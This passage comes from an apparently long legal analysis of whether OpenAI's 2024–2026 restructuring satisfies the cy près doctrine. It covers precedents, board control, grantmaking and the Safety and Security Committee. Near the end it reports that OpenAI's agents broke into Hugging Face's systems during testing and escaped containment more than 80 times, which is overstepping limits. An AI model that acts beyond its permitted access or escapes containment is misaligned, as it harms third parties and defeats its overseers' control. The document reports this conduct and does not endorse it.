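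*The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) recounts the litigation in detail. In its 1984 petition, the foundation argued that the trust had grown so large, and needs elsewhere were so much greater, that spending all the income in Marin was "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient". It did not claim that Marin had run out of charitable needs, and a consultant it hired had found that no amount of giving was likely to eliminate a community's needs.

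Early in the 1986 trial, Judge Homer Thompson excluded evidence about comparable needs in other counties. After nearly six months the foundation withdrew its petition and resigned as trustee. Forty-six objectors who also wanted the money spent more widely kept the case going, so the judge still had to decide the legal question. On 15 August 1986 he held that cy près did not apply. Nobody appealed, so the ruling remains a trial court decision, which does not bind other courts. But Dale thinks the foundation had always needed a broader version of cy près than the law allowed.

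By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not establish impracticability by showing that a rich grantmaker would do more good than a charity that controls an AI company. But the Buck decision does not address OpenAI's argument that it could not raise enough capital, because the San Francisco Foundation had plenty of money for its purpose and wanted to use it elsewhere.

The trial also shows how awkward an impracticability case can be for the charity that brings it. To prove inefficiency, the foundation's lawyers had its own staff testify about the shortcomings of grants it had previously praised. Staff morale suffered, and angry grant recipients became more determined to have the foundation removed. OpenAI would have faced a similar problem, because it had told Congress that nonprofit control kept it focused on its mission and would then have had to prove that this control was preventing the nonprofit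 from carrying out that mission.

### Whether the nonprofit had already lost control

OpenAI could also have argued that the nonprofit no longer had any real control to give up. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. According to Fried and Reiter, Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to join them. Five days after the dismissal the board agreed to bring Altman back, and all but one of the remaining directors agreed to step down.

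A board that cannot dismiss the chief executive arguably has control only on paper. The nonprofit also had only about $19 million in assets of its own in 2022. If it had already lost control in practice, money might be the best tool it had left, particularly if it spent the money on AI safety.

OpenAI would struggle to argue in court that the events of November 2023 left the nonprofit powerless. Its lawyers told California's attorney general that the nonprofit "emerged stronger than ever" from those events, with five new independent directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline.

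Critics have more reason to doubt that the nonprofit is really in charge. OpenAI Report Card, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, found that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. Directors with both roles may be reluctant to overrule the company. But the nonprofit still has the legal power to replace the company's directors with people who aren't on its own board. Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general to ensure that the nonprofit's board had the independence, expertise, staff and budget to do its job. If those measures would work, the original purpose is still practicable, and strengthening the board would be a better remedy than changing the purpose.

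The Buck and du Pont cases both bear on whether a charity may rely on a failure that it helped to cause, but neither settles the question. In the Buck case, the judge observed that the San Francisco Foundation had accepted the trust "fully cognizant" of how much it had grown and what a burden it would be. In the du Pont case, the medical center caused the problem by moving out. The court still considered a new use for the money, but only because the donor had left the center free to leave. OpenAI's certificate contains no similar permission to give up control.

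The April 2025 funding round raises the same difficulty, because OpenAI agreed to the $20 billion condition about four months after announcing that it wanted to restructure. If a charity could agree to a penalty for keeping its structure and then cite the penalty as proof that the structure was unworkable, cy près would offer little protection. Still, refusing any change would not help the public if control really could not be restored. In that case, a court might allow a change but give the directors responsible little say in designing it.

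### Guardians who defeat their own mission

Fried and Reiter make a more general argument against the kind of control that OpenAI's nonprofit has. They call its directors "self-appointed mission guardians" because the directors choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of the mission. Fried and Reiter think such guardians may do too much, harming investors while achieving the opposite of what they intended. They add this to the usual criticism, which is that guardians do too little because they depend on investors' money and on employees who own shares.

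Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to a board dominated by independent directors. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold Unilever securities. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, so the directors' decision ended up entrenching the sales they had wanted to stop.

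Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the board's dismissal of Altman, apparently in part over safety concerns. Altman kept his job, most of the directors lost their seats, and two senior researchers with a reputation for caution, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter add that guardians at only one or two AI companies may achieve little, because other companies will take up the projects they reject.

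Fried and Reiter write about corporate governance, not cy près, but OpenAI could borrow their argument. If nonprofit control tends to backfire, keeping it might be an unreasonable way to pursue the mission. Fried and Reiter do not draw that conclusion. They say they do not know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for society, and they doubt that its current directors will repeat the events of 2023 any time soon. They cite only two failures, and at Ben & Jerry's the arrangement had worked for about two decades without a public dispute.

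The events at OpenAI also fit the opposite explanation. The cautious researchers left after the board lost its fight with Altman, which suggests that the board had too little power or used it badly. Many charities also have self-appointing boards whose decisions sometimes backfire. If that risk made a purpose impracticable, many of them could ask a court for a new purpose.

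## Which substitute would be close enough?

OpenAI would have had to prove that its original purpose was impracticable, and the substitute would have had to be as near as possible to that purpose or, under the looser modern rule, a reasonable approximation of it. In the du Pont case, even the same kind of medical care at another site failed that test. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to bring about an outcome, so a court would probably judge each substitute by how much it could still do to make AGI benefit everyone.

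Chan Loui and Horwitz accept that a nonprofit without control could come close enough. In Bloomberg Law they set three conditions:

1. The nonprofit receives fair market value for its assets, including compensation for losing control and a share in OpenAI's expected growth. It also needs enough liquid resources to operate.
2. Its board is independent of the company, and more than half the members have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners.
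3. Its new work includes monitoring, evaluating and reporting on AI companies, including OpenAI.

Fair value and an independent board would protect any charity that gave up a business, while monitoring AI companies would connect the new work to this charity's purpose. A monitor can publish an alarming finding but cannot stop a company from releasing a model, so Chan Loui and Horwitz would accept a substitute with much less influence than the nonprofit had.

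### A foundation for health care, education and science

The December 2024 plan did not clearly meet any of these conditions. OpenAI did not say how large the nonprofit's stake would be, but press reports in January 2025 put it at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) estimates that this was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. In October 2025 the nonprofit received 26% and also kept control. This suggests that the earlier offer was too low, although the $30 billion figure was unofficial and OpenAI might have raised its offer.

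OpenAI said the nonprofit would hire its own leadership team and staff, which is not the same as having an independent board. OpenAI did not propose that the nonprofit monitor AI companies.

The plan was closer to the original purpose in one respect than some critics allow, because the December 2024 post, which KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* quotes, described a PBC with "the OpenAI mission as its public benefit interest". Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI had not committed to giving the PBC the charitable mission. A court could have counted that description in OpenAI's favor, but probably would not have given it much weight, because the PBC's directors could have balanced the mission against shareholders' interests, and the attorneys general would have lost the oversight they have through the charity.

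The plan also fails when compared with other uses of the same money. The nonprofit could have funded AI safety research, or paid people to scrutinize AI companies, at no greater cost than general grants for health care and education. Even if giving up control had been unavoidable, the proposed program was not the closest substitute available. The looser rule would not have required the closest substitute, but OpenAI would still have had to explain how general grants approximated a purpose about AGI.

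### An independent foundation

Some of OpenAI's critics wanted the nonprofit and the company fully separated. In their 2025 petition, the San Francisco Foundation and its allies in the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked California's attorney general to stop the restructuring and establish the full value of the charitable assets. They wanted those assets to go to one or more separate nonprofits with "a genuinely independent board of directors", dedicated to the public interest and the charitable mission. The consumer group Public Citizen also wanted an independent foundation.

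Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* instead asked the attorneys general to protect the charitable purpose by keeping the nonprofit in control. Both groups opposed the December 2024 plan but disagreed about whether control was worth keeping.

The case for separation relies on what happened while the nonprofit had full control. Public Citizen points out that Altman told the Senate in 2023 that regulating AI was "essential", but by early 2025 the company was calling for self-regulation and for federal law to override state protections. If control did not prevent that change, the public might lose less than the letter's signatories think by exchanging control for money and real independence. The signatories could reply that the board used its power badly and that replacing the directors with better ones would be a smaller change than selling the power.

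Conversions of nonprofit hospitals and health insurers offer a model for separation. In the 1990s Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint. The conversion endowed two independent foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, with a combined total of more than $3 billion. Both make grants to improve health and health care in California. The Massachusetts judges in the Hahnemann case were also willing to let the proceeds of a hospital sale support other hospitals.

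These examples support the petitioners on two points. The charity's wealth went to foundations outside the company's control, and the money stayed in the same field. By that standard, the proceeds of giving up OpenAI should fund work on AI, which counts against the December 2024 plan.

The comparison with health foundations is weaker when we ask whether grants can do the charity's original job. A health foundation can pay a clinic to treat patients whom an insurer or hospital no longer serves. An AI foundation can fund safety research, but it cannot make a developer hold back a dangerous model, and critics doubt that any sum would buy that power.

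An independent foundation would also need access to the company. Under the California Attorney General's 2025 memorandum, the PBC must give the nonprofit the research, models, staff and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. An independent foundation would have no such right unless it negotiated one. Without it, the foundation could monitor only what OpenAI chose to disclose, so a court that approved separation would have good reason to require access.

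The foundation's investments could undermine its independence too. If it kept most of its endowment in OpenAI shares, it would be monitoring a company whose success paid for its grants. Selling the shares gradually would reduce that conflict and give the foundation the liquid resources that Chan Loui and Horwitz think a nonprofit needs.

An independent foundation might approximate the original purpose reasonably well if it had guaranteed access, a diversified endowment and a duty to monitor AI companies. The petitioners wanted the assets to remain dedicated to the charitable mission, so a court might even treat their proposal as a change of means and not apply cy près.

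### The 2025 agreements

The October 2025 restructuring combined a large grants program with narrower control by the nonprofit. No court ruled that this satisfied cy près. Because the nonprofit's mission stayed the same, the attorneys general did not need to decide whether the original mission had become impracticable.

California Attorney General Bonta promised not to object to the restructuring on the condition that the information OpenAI had given him was accurate and the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. He also reserved all rights, and under the memorandum the agreement does not determine either side's rights in other litigation. A court could therefore still examine the restructuring in a suitable case.

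The nonprofit's power over the PBC's directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and no other shareholder can appoint directors. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or, in most cases, create other shares that carry votes for directors.

Other shareholders also have some power over the board. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of them in any 12 months. If the nonprofit voted a 26% stake against a removal, holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it. If the nonprofit sold shares to pay for grants until it held 10%, about three-quarters of the remaining shares would be enough. Large grants could therefore weaken the nonprofit's control somewhat, even though it would keep the power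 to appoint directors.

The agreements also allow the nonprofit to give up control later. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the nonprofit's board decides whether to relinquish the Class N shares, and it must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The attorney general could use that time to hire experts, negotiate or sue, but the agreement does not give him a veto. If the board decided that the nonprofit should only make grants, most of the cy près questions about the December 2024 plan would arise again.

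On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has, in effect, the right to approve the company's actions in this area. It can halt a model's release even if the model's risks fall within the company's own limits. On all other issues, the directors can balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain criticizes the mission-only duty for not explicitly covering lobbying, an area in which Public Citizen saw the company abandoning its earlier position.

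Much depends on what counts as safety and security, which outsiders cannot determine exactly. When Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026, OpenAI had not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

This is much less control than the nonprofit had before the restructuring, when it had management-level authority over the whole business. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to commercialize it. Not For Private Gain reports that the nonprofit no longer has a separate right to govern AGI and that Microsoft's rights no longer exclude it.

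The hybrid is still closer to the original purpose than either kind of foundation, at least on paper. The nonprofit can act on a dangerous model before its release, and the attorneys general can enforce its directors' duty to do so. An independent foundation would have an advantage only if the nonprofit's directors did not use their powers.

### How much the nonprofit gives away

In December 2026, The New York Times reported on the nonprofit's first tax filing since the restructuring. According to an extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the nonprofit had about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, of which $140.2 billion was equity in the company and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations that year.

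Those grants came to about 0.025% of its year-end assets. That percentage is misleading, though, because the nonprofit started the year with only about $14 million on hand and did not receive its current shareholding until 28 October. A charity could hardly have planned and paid out billions of dollars in the remaining two months.

The record for 2026 is a better guide. In March the nonprofit said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, about 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025. A Chinese technology news site reported in early December that the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and paid out hundreds of millions (IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026)).

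American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year. As Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, the rule does not apply to the nonprofit because it is a public charity. If the rule did apply, 5% of $167 billion would be more than $8 billion a year.

Not For Private Gain compares the nonprofit's plans with the 5% rule anyway and calls the pace too slow. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. Almost all its wealth is in one company that has not gone public, which makes rapid giving harder. But Altman said in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he was right, money for managing the arrival of AGI would be most useful if the nonprofit spent it soon.

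The nearness test depends as much on what the money pays for as on the amount. The OpenAI Foundation lists three initial programs: life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. AI resilience is closest to the legal purpose because it funds technical ways to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. The life sciences program uses AI to speed up work on diagnostics and treatments, which fits the certificate's language about distributing the technology's benefits.

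Some other grants are harder to connect to AGI. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American organizations that provide community services, arts or local journalism. The fund is meant to help them explore AI, but the grants are unrestricted and recipients do not have to use any AI tool. Such grants would be a poor substitute for control of an AI company. They are easier to defend if the charity also oversees such a company, because they do not have to achieve the charity's whole purpose alone.

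Not For Private Gain considers the announced grant areas consistent with the mission but warns that the nonprofit may pay for things the company would otherwise have funded. The nonprofit was a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses. If OpenAI's business would have contributed anyway, the charity's money bought little extra public benefit.

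### How the nonprofit uses its control

The best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee has real power is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that the company had not resisted. An outside foundation could not have done this. OpenAI has not explained which models the committee delayed or why.

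The committee's role in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, is less clear. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the agents. The power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack, because the attack happened during testing. The committee also oversees model development, but it can do so only if it learns about problems long before a release.

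Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had been hiring people to run its grants. At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He answered that the PBC does AI research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

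Taylor was answering a narrow question, and the nonprofit can supervise a company without its own laboratory. But his description leaves out the oversight role that makes the hybrid closer to the original purpose. OpenAI's lawyers had also described control partly as a source of money, telling California's attorney general in 2025 that it would ensure "prioritized" and "sustained" funding for charitable activities.

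The nonprofit has a right to extra shares if the share price rises tenfold, which gives its directors another reason to think about money. Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the committee to favor speed when caution would serve the public better.

Critics told CalMatters in 2025 that the company could end up directing the nonprofit, and the membership of the two boards gives that concern some support. In early September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who had joined both boards in July, ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. This board would probably not meet the independence condition that Chan Loui and Horwitz set for a nonprofit without control of the company.

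The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to add a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined that board and its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI Report Card later counted nine shared directors, which leaves two such nonprofit-only directors. OpenAI therefore seems to have met the requirement, probably by appointing Christiano.

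In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. His appointment gives the committee more technical expertise and an openly worried member, but two directors cannot outvote the other nine on the full board.

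The public has little information to judge this oversight by. The agreements require the PBC to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October, and OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain completed its September review.

In November 2026 Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). On the first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta bases the suit on California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which also apply to ordinary businesses. In the introduction, he treats the charity and the company together as "OpenAI" and does not invoke the 2025 agreement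 or the nonprofit's charitable duties.

Some of Bonta's allegations could still matter under the agreement. He says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents. The 2025 memorandum commits OpenAI to meet regularly with his office and provide timely information about its operations and progress toward the mission. If OpenAI withheld information it owed him under those terms, he could bring a separate claim in the San Francisco Superior Court, where he filed the current suit.
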